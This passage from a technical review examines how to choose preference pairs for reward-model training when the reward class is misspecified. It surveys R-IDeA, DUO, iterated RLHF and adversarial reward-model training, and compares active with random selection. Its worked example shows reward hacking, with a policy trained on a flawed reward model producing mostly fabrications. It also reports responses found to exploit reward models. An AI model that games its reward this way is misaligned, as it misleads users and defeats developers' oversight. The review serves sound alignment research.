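The R-IDeA rule multiplies three scores. The first is the expected information gain. The second is higher if adding the point makes the labelled sample look more like the target distribution. The third is higher if the current fit is far from a second model, g, which stands in for the unknown f̄. g is trained to match the labels so far while staying at a distance from the current fit.

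The justification for the last score has a gap. Tang and colleagues state that a point is de-amplifying whenever the fit is far enough from f̄, but the direction also matters. Suppose the truth f* is 0, the best function f̄ predicts 1 and the current fit f̂ predicts −5. The fit is far from f̄ but on the other side of the truth, so the product (f̂ − f̄)(f̄ − f*) is −6 and the point is not de-amplifying. In practice, the score favours points where two models that both fit the labels make different predictions, like the disagreement rules described earlier. That could help for reasons unrelated to de-amplification.

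They tested the rule in three simulations.

| Task | What is wrong with the fitted model | Points selected |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the curve 1 + 2x − 0.5x² | It is a straight line | 10, in each of 20 runs |
| Locate two sound sources | It assumes strengths of 1 instead of 0.4, and the wrong background level | 30 |
| Time blood samples after a dose of a drug | It has two absorption pathways instead of one | 10 |

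In the main comparisons, R-IDeA had the lowest error on all three tasks, ahead of random selection, information gain alone and a version without the last score. On the sound and blood-sample tasks, the points it chose were also the least representative of the target, so matching the target can't fully explain its low error.

De-amplification on the target can't explain the curve-fitting result either. The best line's errors are uncorrelated with every other line over the target distribution, so the cross term in the decomposition is zero. The task also strongly favours rules that guard against misfit. With unlimited labels, the best line has a mean squared error of 5.7, compared with 34 for a line through the two ends, and the noise variance is at most 0.1. Under the earlier formula for a straight line, random selection would catch up with information gain before the first label, so the task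 can't show how many labels information gain saves when the misfit is small.

The results also depend on two settings, the weight on representativeness and the minimum distance from g. Some values made R-IDeA worse than random selection on the sound and blood-sample tasks, and neither low nor high values were consistently best. Tang and colleagues leave a method for choosing the settings to future work. They could compare settings against the true function in these simulations, but a developer collecting preferences can't.

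### What carries over to pairwise preferences

The classification results apply to preferences if we treat each pair of outputs as an item and the winner as its label. Each reward function then acts as a classifier that predicts the winner, and bounding the error of these classifiers requires neither the Bradley–Terry formula nor a correct reward class. A², the lower bound and Hanneke's result therefore apply, provided that the pairs are independent draws from the target distribution.

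However, a guarantee about which output wins doesn't cover the size of the reward gaps. In the three-output example, α = −0.43 and α = −2 predict the same winner for every pair, so they have the same classification error. But the predicted chance that output 2 beats output 1 is 70% with α = −0.43 and 98% with α = −2.

The importance-weighted method from Beygelzimer and colleagues comes closest to the usual way of fitting a reward model. The convergence guarantee described earlier covers the log loss with bounded rewards. They also prove that after seeing T pairs, the learner does nearly as well as it would have with labels for all of them. But they don't guarantee a useful saving in labels for typical preference data, as the calculation of 16T above shows.

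The regression results have not been proved for comparisons. The formula for the straight line, the factor of √d, the leverage-score guarantee and the bound from Tang and colleagues all assume numerical outcomes and squared error. A comparison records only which output won, and a misfit in the reward gap changes the probability of that win by an amount that depends on the gap. The earlier theorems for preference queries handle this, but only when the reward class contains the true reward function.

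## Which reward errors matter once a policy is trained?

Most of the results so far concern a reward model's average error on a fixed set of pairs. But training a policy shows users more of the outputs that the reward model rates highest, whether or not those ratings are correct. Overrating a bad output can therefore do far more harm than underrating it by the same amount. Training also changes the target distribution, because the reward model now has to be accurate on the new policy's outputs.

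### A more accurate reward model and a worse policy

If the policy class is flexible enough, training with the usual penalty produces the policy

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r̂(y)/β),

where π₀ is the base policy and r̂ the predicted reward. Overrating an output by δ multiplies its weight by e^(δ/β). Suppose the base policy answers a question in four ways, and a developer has two reward models, F and S.

| Output | Share under base policy | True reward | F | S |
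|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 30% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Short answer | 40% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vague answer | 29% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fabrication | 1% | −2 | 5 | −2 |

F is wrong only about the fabrication, while S swaps the short and vague answers. On random pairs of different outputs from the base policy, F ranks the better output first 97% of the time and S only 65% of the time. F also has lower log loss, with an average KL divergence from the truth of 0.11 nats, compared with 0.21 for S. Yet S produces a better policy than F at every penalty strength in the next table.

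| Penalty β | Fabrications, trained on F | Average reward according to F | True average reward, trained on F | True average reward, trained on S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.54 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.55 | 0.50 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 4.74 | −1.69 | 1.75 |

As the penalty weakens, the reward according to F keeps rising, while the true reward rises slightly and then collapses. This is the reward hacking described earlier, also called reward overoptimisation. If F had underrated the fabrication by 7, training would only have made this already rare output less likely.

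F's accuracy depends on which policy supplies the pairs. With β = 1, fabrications appear in 61% of the pairs of different outputs from the trained policy, up from 3% before training. F's accuracy on the new pairs is therefore 39%. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) warn in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that comparing average scores can miss errors among the highest-rated outputs, which have the most influence on training.

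### Where a limited reward class is accurate

If every output had its own score, labels on the fabrication would correct F's score without making other scores less accurate. When the reward class is too small, the query distribution determines which outputs the fitted model scores correctly, as in the earlier three-output example.

Suppose outputs differ only in their level of detail, x. Under the base policy, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The true reward is 2x − x²/2, so people want more detail up to x = 2 and less beyond that. The reward model can express only αx. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it minimises the squared error in the reward gap, with unlimited labels. If the labelled pairs come from a policy with average detail μ and the same variance, the fitted slope is

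α = 2 − μ.

Pairs from the base policy give α = 2, the best slope for that policy's outputs. Training on this reward moves the average detail to α/β, which is 4 when β = 0.5. At that point people want less detail, but the reward model still scores more detailed outputs higher. The true average reward is −0.5, the same as before training.

Importance weights that target the base policy's distribution don't help, because they would restore the same slope of 2. The slope has to be right for the trained policy. Here the ideal policy has an average detail of 1.33. Labels on pairs from around that point would give α = 0.67, and training with that slope would bring the policy's average to 1.33, but the developer doesn't know that point in advance. A reward class that included x² would avoid the problem, because it would contain the true reward.

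### Querying what the policy does now

An obvious response is to label outputs from the current policy. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed this for simulated robots. Many robot-learning methods store past behaviour, keep training on it, and pick queries from it. Hu and colleagues found that these queries often showed behaviour that the current policy had largely abandoned. They called this query–policy misalignment and suggested it as a reason why choosing queries by disagreement often barely beats random selection.

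Their remedy was to choose random pairs from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. In tests on three walking and running tasks, this change alone considerably improved an existing method, PEBBLE. Their full method also trains more often on recent behaviour and cuts each labelled clip into many shorter ones. With 100 labels on a walking task, averaged over five runs, it scored 803 (standard deviation 133), compared with 389 (standard deviation 163) for PEBBLE and 949 for training on the true reward. Most of the labels came from a program that knew the true reward, but the method also beat PEBBLE in a test with 100 labels from two people.

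Hu and colleagues justify the approach with an error bound. If the average reward error on the current policy's behaviour is at most ε, the average error in its estimated long-run reward is at most

ε/(1 − γ) + α_Q,

where γ is the discount on future rewards and α_Q is the error from estimating long-run reward. With their γ of 0.99, the reward error can grow a hundredfold. The bound doesn't require a correct reward class, but it doesn't show that a limited class can make ε small, and it covers only the current policy. On some tasks, progress stalled once labelling stopped, as we would expect if the reward model was accurate only near the behaviour it had labels for.

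Limiting queries to recent behaviour leaves out older behaviour that the policy might still produce. At the 2025 AAAI conference, Feng, Jiang and colleagues, in *DUO*, proposed choosing stored trajectories by their likelihood under the current policy instead of their age. The method has three steps:

1. It adds up the log probabilities of the actions in each trajectory and samples trajectories in proportion to how far they exceed the average, then cuts them into segments and pairs these at random.
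2. It discards pairs on which every reward model in an ensemble predicts the same winner, and ranks the rest by the difference between the highest and lowest predicted win probabilities.
3. It groups the top-ranked pairs by their predicted reward differences over time and queries one pair from each group, to avoid near-duplicates.

On seven control tasks, DUO generally performed better or learned faster than five earlier methods. It did slightly worse than Hu and colleagues' method on one running task and with a simulated teacher that made mistakes. In a test with one human user and 150 queries, DUO taught a four-legged robot to stand and wave a leg in all ten evaluations, while PEBBLE's robot hardly stood up. Feng and colleagues did not test DUO on language models.

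DUO shares the weakness of other ensemble rules. If every model overrated the fabrication as F does, the second step would discard every pair that could expose the mistake. Importance weights can't correct for this, because the discarded pairs can never be selected.

### Choosing pairs by their effect on the policy

A more direct approach is to work out how an error in each estimated parameter would change the policy, and choose pairs that reduce the most costly errors. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier method by Lindner and colleagues that picks the queries expected to reveal most about the optimal policy, but they consider it computationally demanding. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a cheaper criterion for DPO. The developer generates many outputs for each prompt and decides, before collecting any labels, what share of the label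 budget each pair should get. The best shares D minimise

tr(I(θ*) Σ_D(θ*)⁺).

θ* is the parameter vector of the best policy. Σ_D measures how precisely labels with shares D determine the parameters, and ⁺ denotes an inverse that ignores directions no comparison can reveal. I measures how much the policy's output probabilities change with each parameter. The criterion has the same form as the trace in the covariate-shift bound from Ge and colleagues, but I describes the policy instead of a fixed target distribution.

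Near the optimum, the loss in the policy's objective (true reward minus the penalty) is roughly quadratic in the parameter error, weighted by I. With n labels, the covariance of that error is of order Σ_D⁺/n, so the expected loss is of order tr(I Σ_D⁺)/n. Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form, which differ only by constants once n is large enough. If every output has its own parameter and all labels are equally informative, the trace is proportional to the variance of the estimated reward gap between two outputs, averaged over pairs drawn from the best policy.

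The developer doesn't know θ* before labelling, so Han and colleagues substitute the parameters of the base policy. They prove that the resulting design is worse than the ideal one by at most a constant factor, though that factor depends on how far the best policy is from the base policy. In simulations that satisfied their assumptions, the substitute did almost as well as the ideal design, and both needed fewer labels than uniform sampling of pairs. Favouring outputs that the base policy often produces did poorly, probably because rare outputs then get too few labels, and a large error on one of them can make it common after training.

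They also trained language models to compare the criterion with an arbitrary choice of prompts or pairs. For film reviews, GPT-2 Large learned from 175 selected comparisons and achieved a better tradeoff between positive sentiment and drift from the base policy. For chat, a model with 2.8 billion parameters learned from half or 60% of a pool of 160,800 pairs, and a language-model judge preferred its answers more often. These tests don't show whether the criterion beats rules based on uncertainty or disagreement.

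The guarantee assumes realisability, meaning that the policy class contains the best policy and that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. Han and colleagues list this among the limitations. The assumption matters because the criterion can give little weight to pairs that include a fabrication. In the four-output example with β = 1, that weight is about 0.1% under the best policy and 3% with the base policy as a substitute. Such low weights are reasonable if the reward model will end up nearly correct, because training on it will then make fabrications rarer. But if the reward class can't express how bad fabrications are and training promotes them, these pairs become the most important ones to get right.

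DUO and the method from Hu and colleagues have no such guarantee, but both fit their rewards with the Bradley–Terry formula. Han and colleagues also describe PILAF (2025), which changes how the policy generates outputs so that the gradient of the preference loss aligns with that of the true objective. PILAF is for developers who label in several rounds, while Han and colleagues' own criterion is for a batch chosen before any feedback.

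### Repeated rounds of labelling

Labelling the current policy's outputs fits the reward model to those outputs, but training then changes which outputs the policy produces. In the detail example, suppose the developer labels outputs from each new policy, refits α, and retrains from the base policy with β = 0.5. The next table compares the results of fitting α to only the latest labels with those of fitting it to an equal number of labels from every round.

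| Round | Average detail, latest labels only | True average reward | Average detail, all labels pooled | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −4 | −16.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 12 | −48.5 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 4 | −20 | −240.5 | 1.33 | 1.28 |

With only the latest labels, each correction overshoots by more than the last. The pooled labels cover both sides of the peak, and the policy settles at the ideal average detail of 1.33. A stronger penalty also prevents the overshooting. If β is above 1, each step is small enough for the policy to reach that average with the latest labels alone.

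Wolf and colleagues tested repeated labelling with language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers and labelled pairs for 1,000 prompts in each of four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the labels had 70 million. After the first round, optimising the policy far from its starting point drove its true score below zero. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive, though some overoptimisation remained and most methods gained little after the third round.

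Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, but using only the latest 1,000 labels also prevented the collapse. This result shows that the growing overshoot in the detail example is not inevitable, and suggests that fresh outputs helped even without extra labels. Much of the further gain from pooling probably came from having more labels, since a 1,000-label sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest 1,000 alone.

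Restarting the policy from its base version each round was the most reliable approach. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in round two and didn't recover, and its average true score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Reward models with 160 million parameters did better than those with 70 million. This fits the idea that the smaller class was too limited, but larger models may also generalise better from the same labels. The experiment used random pairs from each policy, so it didn't test selection rules.

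Performance fell when Hu and colleagues chose 20% or 50% of their queries from the whole store of past behaviour. A developer might choose such queries to prepare for later policies, since they can include outputs the current policy seldom produces. But Hu and colleagues argue that these queries find high-reward behaviour only by chance. Past behaviour is also a poor guide to what the policy will do next. The policy in their experiments found new behaviour through its built-in exploration, and removing that exploration also reduced performance.

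### Finding outputs the reward model overrates

Another option is to search for the outputs that training would wrongly promote and label them before they become common. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. One reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Responses that one reward model wrongly scored highly seldom got high scores from the others, so a developer who switches reward models would probably have to search again.

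They added about 1,000 pairs of this kind to an ordinary preference dataset and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, but a policy trained on the new model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. In a separate test with a simulated judge, the policy's best score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the score fell less with further training. As with F, the average accuracy did not reveal the errors that mattered.

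Bukharin and colleagues labeled the added pairs without annotators, by assuming that an ordinary response was always better than the adversarial one. Four annotators checked similar pairs for three public reward models and agreed with this assumption in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model. A developer with a label budget could instead have annotators label these pairs.

Disagreement between the two reward models was a useful warning of low quality only when it was extreme. Its correlation with true quality was −0.70 among the adversarial responses but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. The search also misses any bad output that both models overrate. The procedure took about three times as much compute as standard RLHF.

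Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse. They suspect overfitting, because the adversarial responses were not very diverse. A reward model that cannot fit the preferences could cause the same decline without overfitting, because each extra label on strange outputs shifts the fit away from ordinary ones.

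## What have experiments found when active selection is compared with random selection?

Some experiments report that active selection needs only a fraction of the labels that random selection needs, while others report no benefit or even a loss. Few were designed to study misspecification, so their relevance to it depends on who or what supplied the labels and whether the learner's reward class could have reproduced them.

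### Robots, games and summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They fitted three reward networks and collected labels for the tenth of candidate pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. To test this rule, they repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs, using 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. They report that selecting by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, say that it improved performance on about three quarters of the tasks.

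The labels in this test came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The networks could probably represent that reward, but the response model was wrong because it included the 10% chance, mentioned earlier, that a person answers at random, and the program never made a mistake. This error doesn't necessarily change which clip scores higher, so the test provides little evidence about reward classes that can't represent the preferences.

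Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training, which worked poorly. In Pong, the trained player sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless rallies. They attribute this to the policy's behaviour changing during training, the same problem that Hu and colleagues later called query–policy misalignment.

Gleave and Irving found that uncertainty sampling, ensemble disagreement and a form of Thompson sampling all did about as well as random selection at choosing human comparisons to train a reward model. They took about 93,000 existing comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, hid the labels, and used each rule to choose 4,096 to reveal. Each choice was one of 16 random pairs. The reward model had 417 million parameters, and they averaged the results over five runs. They found the same with 1,024 labels, and when they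 tested the reward models on summaries of news articles. They knew of no earlier work that had actively selected human comparisons for fine-tuning a language model.

The experiment left little room for improvement, because even with all 93,000 labels the same model agreed with annotators only 62% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. Gleave and Irving also found a problem with the selection rules, because an ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its error. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it as an artificial annotator whose choice probabilities they knew exactly, so they could check whether an ensemble disagreed most on the pairs it was most wrong about. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three models and at most 0.36 with 42. They suspect the models were too alike because all of them started from the same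 pretrained network.

The artificial annotator was a reward model of the same general kind as the learner, so the learner could probably fit its preferences exactly or nearly so. Even with this annotator, disagreement predicted error poorly. Misspecification may have contributed to the failure with human labels, but it isn't needed to explain that failure.

Later work has tried to fix both problems. ActiveUltraFeedback penalises its reward heads for becoming too similar, and the methods of Hu et al. and Feng et al. choose queries that match the current policy's behaviour.

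### Simulated people who don't fit the model

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested misspecification directly in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They were interested in questions such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each simulated person assigned utilities to the two options and chose the option with the higher utility, and the learner fitted a linear classifier to the differences between the options' features. The researchers compared random selection with the smallest-gap rule and an information-gain rule. Each setting had 50 simulated people, who answered between 5 and 50 comparisons about options with 3 to 15 features. The learner then predicted their answers to 1,000 new comparisons.

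In the simulations where people's utilities were linear, both rules were more accurate than random selection while the preferences stayed the same. The next table shows the results for nonlinear utilities.

| How the simulated person decided | Active compared with random selection |
|---|---|
| With a shallow decision tree | Information gain slightly better after 30 comparisons if there were many features; both rules similar or worse if there were few |
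| With interactions between features | Both rules could do better after 30 comparisons if there were far fewer interactions than features |
| With some features hidden from the learner | The advantage shrank as the number of hidden features grew |

If the hidden features are independent of the visible ones, they act like noise, and a linear function can still predict the likelier winner of every pair. Active selection can still lose its advantage in this case, because the smallest-gap rule picks pairs whose visible features almost balance, where the hidden features determine the answer. With decision trees or interactions, by contrast, there may be no linear function that predicts the winner of every pair.

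Active selection loses its early advantage in the experiment, but the experiment stops too soon to show the lasting harm that the theory predicts. With up to 15 features, 50 comparisons leave a lot of chance error. In the earlier formula for when random selection catches up, either a large sampling bias δ or a low efficiency k could explain the lost advantage, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

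Keswani and colleagues also simulated two kinds of noise. In the first, they added a random error to the difference in utility. The information-gain rule still beat random selection, but the smallest-gap rule lost its advantage when the noise was high. In the second, they redrew the person's feature weights before every comparison, and neither rule beat random selection at almost every noise level.

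Drawing new weights each time is statistically the same as sending each comparison to a different annotator from a population with varied preferences. If the weights average w* and each varies independently with variance σ²/d, where d is the number of features, the first option wins with probability

Φ(√d w*ᵀz / (σ‖z‖)),

where z is the feature difference and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every feature difference leaves this probability unchanged, because the annotators' disagreement doubles too. With the first kind of noise, doubling the differences makes the answer more reliable. A rule can therefore find cleaner labels by choosing pairs with larger differences when the noise is in the answers, but not when it comes from varied preferences. This may be why selection helped in one case and not the other.

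In a third set of simulations, people changed their preferences partway through. When there were ten features and the change came after 20 or 30 comparisons, both rules often did no better than random selection from then on, and sometimes did worse. The rules had selected queries based on answers that no longer applied. The same could happen in a labelling project that revises its instructions halfway through.

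### Active selection in online DPO

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO. Their active rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's outputs are least predictable, then picks from those the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implicit reward. They trained four policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labels came from three reward models and three versions of GPT-5. They measured success by win rate, which is how often an automated judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's.

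The experiments covered 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, with three runs for each. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations, and active selection in 10. In the next table, Beaver, DeBERTa and the GPT-5 models are judges, and the last two columns give the average percentage-point change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

| Task, policy and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, active |
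|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| General, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

With GPT-5 as the judge, the policy trained on actively selected pairs lost to its starting version slightly more often than it won. Active selection looks best for Gemma-2B on harmlessness, where random selection sometimes destroyed the policy's general abilities. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilise training when a policy is prone to such collapses.

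The evidence for that is weak. For Gemma-2B with Beaver, the loss of 9.6 points under random selection has a standard deviation of 15.9, about what we would expect if one of the three runs fell by 28 points and the other two hardly changed. Across all 27 combinations, the benchmark average fell by more than nine points in six under random selection and three under active selection. Chance could easily produce that difference. In the last row of the table, the average collapsed only under active selection. On general instructions with a different judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points under both methods.

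A high win rate did not always mean a better policy. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver, the policy's answers grew shorter until all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet its win rate according to Beaver was above 70%.

Oh and colleagues attribute the result to strong pretraining and to candidate outputs that are already informative, so the policy learns nearly as much from random pairs as from selected ones. They didn't vary the amount of pretraining to test this, and they tried only one active selection rule. That rule may also contribute to the result. Implicit reward measures how far the policy has moved from its starting version, so at the start of training every gap is zero and the second step has no basis for choosing between pairs. Later, the rule favours the pairs on which training has already changed the policy most.

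Oh and colleagues varied the source of the labels, but not the mismatch between those labels and what the policy could express. They don't report how closely each policy could have fitted its judge's preferences, so their results can't show whether misspecification cancelled out a benefit from active selection or there was no benefit to begin with.

### One sixth of the labels

Melikidze and colleagues report a result much more favourable to active selection. They generated 30 outputs for each prompt, used different rules to choose two of them, and had a language model supply the label. They then trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model on each resulting dataset, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The next table gives the gains over that starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02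 for reward models as too small to count.

| How the pair was chosen | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Double Reverse Thompson Sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
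| One large and one small Qwen model, no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The two rules that select for large gaps beat random selection on both measures. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, they also produced better policies than random selection did with 60,000, hence the claim that one sixth of the labels is enough. But their reward models needed about 40,000 labels to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection. The three rules from the dueling-bandit literature produced worse policies than random selection, and two of them also produced worse reward models.

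The method in the last row of the table makes the saving harder to interpret. It always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and treats the larger model's answer as better. It needs no annotators, yet it produced the best policy under DPO. Much of the benefit for policies may therefore come from contrasting good outputs with bad ones, which doesn't require learning anything new about what annotators prefer. The method was by far the worst for training a reward model. It also produced much worse policies when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two other training algorithms, while the two large-gap rules remained among the best.

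More than half of Double Reverse Thompson Sampling's lead over random selection came from one of the four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers. Its results may reflect some of the same preferences as the labels, which also came from a language model. Melikidze and colleagues also tuned the settings of the active selection methods, which gave those methods an advantage because random selection has no settings to tune. A developer would need labels to do the same tuning, which would reduce the number of labels saved by active selection.

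The judge scored each output separately, so its preferences always followed a single ranking, apart from ties. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when preferences form cycles or annotators disagree. It also doesn't measure whether the reward model was misspecified, meaning unable to match the judge's scores exactly.

### Human labels and a linear reward

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, by Zhao and Jun, tested a greedy rule that selects near-ties where the model's prediction is still uncertain. The experiment used human labels from HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The reward was a weighted sum of features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and each rule requested labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, the reward model trained on the greedy rule's choices predicted held-out human preferences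 more accurately than those trained with random selection or four other active rules.

The researchers also used the fitted reward models to choose the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models then evaluated the choices. On average, the greedy rule did better than every alternative according to both evaluating models and at all three label budgets, but some of the confidence intervals for the differences included zero.

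This is the most encouraging result for a developer who suspects that the reward class is too small. Misspecification is likely here because a linear reward on frozen features is a restrictive class and the labels mix answers to two different questions. Random splits give the training pool and the test pairs the same distribution, so a large sampling bias could have shown up as lower accuracy. The greedy rule still had higher accuracy. But the experiment doesn't show how large the misfit was, or whether the advantage would last with more labels.

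D-optimal design, one of the other rules, did well at first and then stopped improving, as we would expect under misspecification. Zhao and Jun's explanation is that it doesn't use the answers, so it couldn't concentrate on near-ties. Sampling bias could also produce this pattern, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

They also tested their multi-round algorithm, instead of the greedy rule, on artificial labels generated from a linear reward inside the reward class. The pool had 60 pairs with large reward gaps and 40 near-ties whose features differed in almost the same way. The multi-round algorithm did better than random selection and the four other active rules. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the near-ties and did much worse than the other rules. On the human data, it had eventually come close to the greedy rule. A selection rule can therefore fail badly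 even when the reward class is correct. The test counted the pairs for which each model's own uncertainty estimate indicated a clear winner. This measure is reasonable when the reward class is correct, but under misspecification it could favor overconfident models.

In a smaller test, *LEMUR* (2026) trained simulated robots to satisfy teachers with conflicting preferences. Choosing the most uncertain pairs of clips from a pool ten times larger than needed gave a modest gain over random selection, but clip length mattered considerably more than which clips the teachers compared. Christiano and colleagues had also found longer clips more helpful per comparison, although people took longer to judge them. A developer may therefore save more labels by changing what annotators see in each comparison than by changing the selection rule.

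### Why the results conflict

Oh et al. and Melikidze et al. both found that some active rules do worse than random selection for training a policy. Their results differ on large gaps, which helped in one experiment but not in the other.

The two experiments used very different candidates. Melikidze and colleagues drew on 30 models from 12 families, some much weaker than others, so a rule could easily find a good answer and a bad one. In online DPO, all the candidates come from one policy and are likely to be closer in quality. The experiments also measured the gap between candidates differently. DeltaUCB uses an ensemble of reward heads trained on the labels so far, while the rule in online DPO uses the policy's implicit reward, which starts at zero for every output.

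The two experiments drew their random pairs from different sources. In online DPO, the pairs came from the current policy, so they already had the advantage that Hu and colleagues found for recent behaviour. ActiveUltraFeedback drew them from a fixed collection of other models' answers. A selection rule that beats random pairs from a fixed collection might not beat random pairs from the current policy.

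The results of the two studies with human labels differ for other reasons. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned whole networks and used an ensemble whose disagreement predicted error poorly. Zhao and Jun trained only a linear layer, for which a formula gives the approximate uncertainty. They also averaged over 50 runs instead of five. If runs varied by similar amounts in both studies, Zhao and Jun's standard errors would be about three times smaller, so they could detect a modest benefit that Gleave and Irving would miss.

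Results also depend on the outcome measured. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the method that uses no labels produced the highest-scoring policies but the lowest-scoring reward models. In online DPO, a policy could produce empty answers and still have a high win rate.

Whether active selection is worth using to save labels depends on what the labels cost. Oh and colleagues measured 181 seconds for each cycle of selection and training with the active rule, compared with 9 seconds for random selection, and consider this 20-fold increase hard to justify. Their view is reasonable when a reward model supplies labels almost for free, but may not be when people supply them. Even if a cycle produced only one label, the extra 172 seconds would cost about 19 cents on a processor that rents for $4 an hour. Gleave and Irving assume that a person needs five minutes to compare two summaries, which costs about 60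 cents at the US minimum wage. A rule that halved the number of human labels would then save more than it cost for summaries, but not for the robot clips, which contractors judged in three to five seconds.

### Which experiments test misspecification?

The next table shows where the labels came from and whether the learner could have reproduced the preferences behind them.

| Experiment | Source of labels | Inside the learner's class? | Active compared with random selection |
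|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Program using the true reward | Reward probably yes, response model no | Better on most tasks, worse on some |
| Gleave and Irving | Humans | Unknown | No clear difference |
| Keswani and colleagues | Simulated people | No, by varying amounts | Advantage shrinks as the misfit grows |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 | Unknown | No consistent advantage |
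| Melikidze and colleagues | Language model | Unknown | Large-gap rules better, some others worse |
| Zhao and Jun, HH-RLHF | Humans | Probably not | Greedy rule better |
| Zhao and Jun, artificial data | Linear reward | Yes | Multi-round algorithm better, uncertainty sampling worse |
| *LEMUR* | Simulated teachers | Unknown | Slightly better |

Only Keswani and colleagues varied the misfit while keeping the selection rules the same, so theirs is the only experiment in the table where a change in the results can be attributed to misfit. Their finding agrees with the gamble simulations from Sloman and colleagues, where more misfit generally meant more bias. But both studies used small models and simulated people. The experiments with language models are more realistic, though we can't tell from them how much of a success or failure is due to misfit.

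For a direct test with a language model, experimenters could run the same selection rules twice on the same pool, once with human labels and once with artificial labels that the reward class can reproduce. They could fit a reward model to all the human labels and draw the artificial labels at random from its predicted probabilities, so that the two sets were about equally noisy. If active selection helped less with the human labels, misspecification would be a likely reason. They would also need enough labels to distinguish sampling bias from chance error. Gleave and Irving had both human and artificial annotators for the same summaries, but they compared the selection rules only on the human labels.

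## How can a learner find out that its reward model is wrong, and what should it ask then?

To find out whether a reward model fits a particular group of annotators, a developer has to compare its predictions with their answers. The developer can't learn this from published experiments or from the model's own uncertainty, which, as we saw earlier, can shrink to almost nothing while every member of the reward class is wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) made the point about uncertainty for robots in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. A robot that tracks its uncertainty compares candidate objectives only with one another, so it can't detect that the right one is missing.

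### An audit with 400 labels

The most direct test uses an audit set, a random sample of pairs from the target distribution that annotators label and the developer keeps out of training. Suppose, as before, that annotators want long answers to essay questions and short answers to factual ones. Half the prompts are of each type, and the two answers in every pair differ in length by the same amount. The longer answer wins 75% of the time on essay questions and 35% of the time on factual ones. A reward model with a single weight for length has to give the longer answer the same probability of winning in every pair, and with enough random training labels that probability settles at 55%. A typical audit would look like this:

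| Audit pairs | Predicted wins for the longer answer | Actual wins | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 55% | 220 (55%) | 0 | 2.5 points |
| 200 essay questions | 55% | 150 (75%) | +20 points | 3.5 points |
| 200 factual questions | 55% | 70 (35%) | −20 points | 3.5 points |

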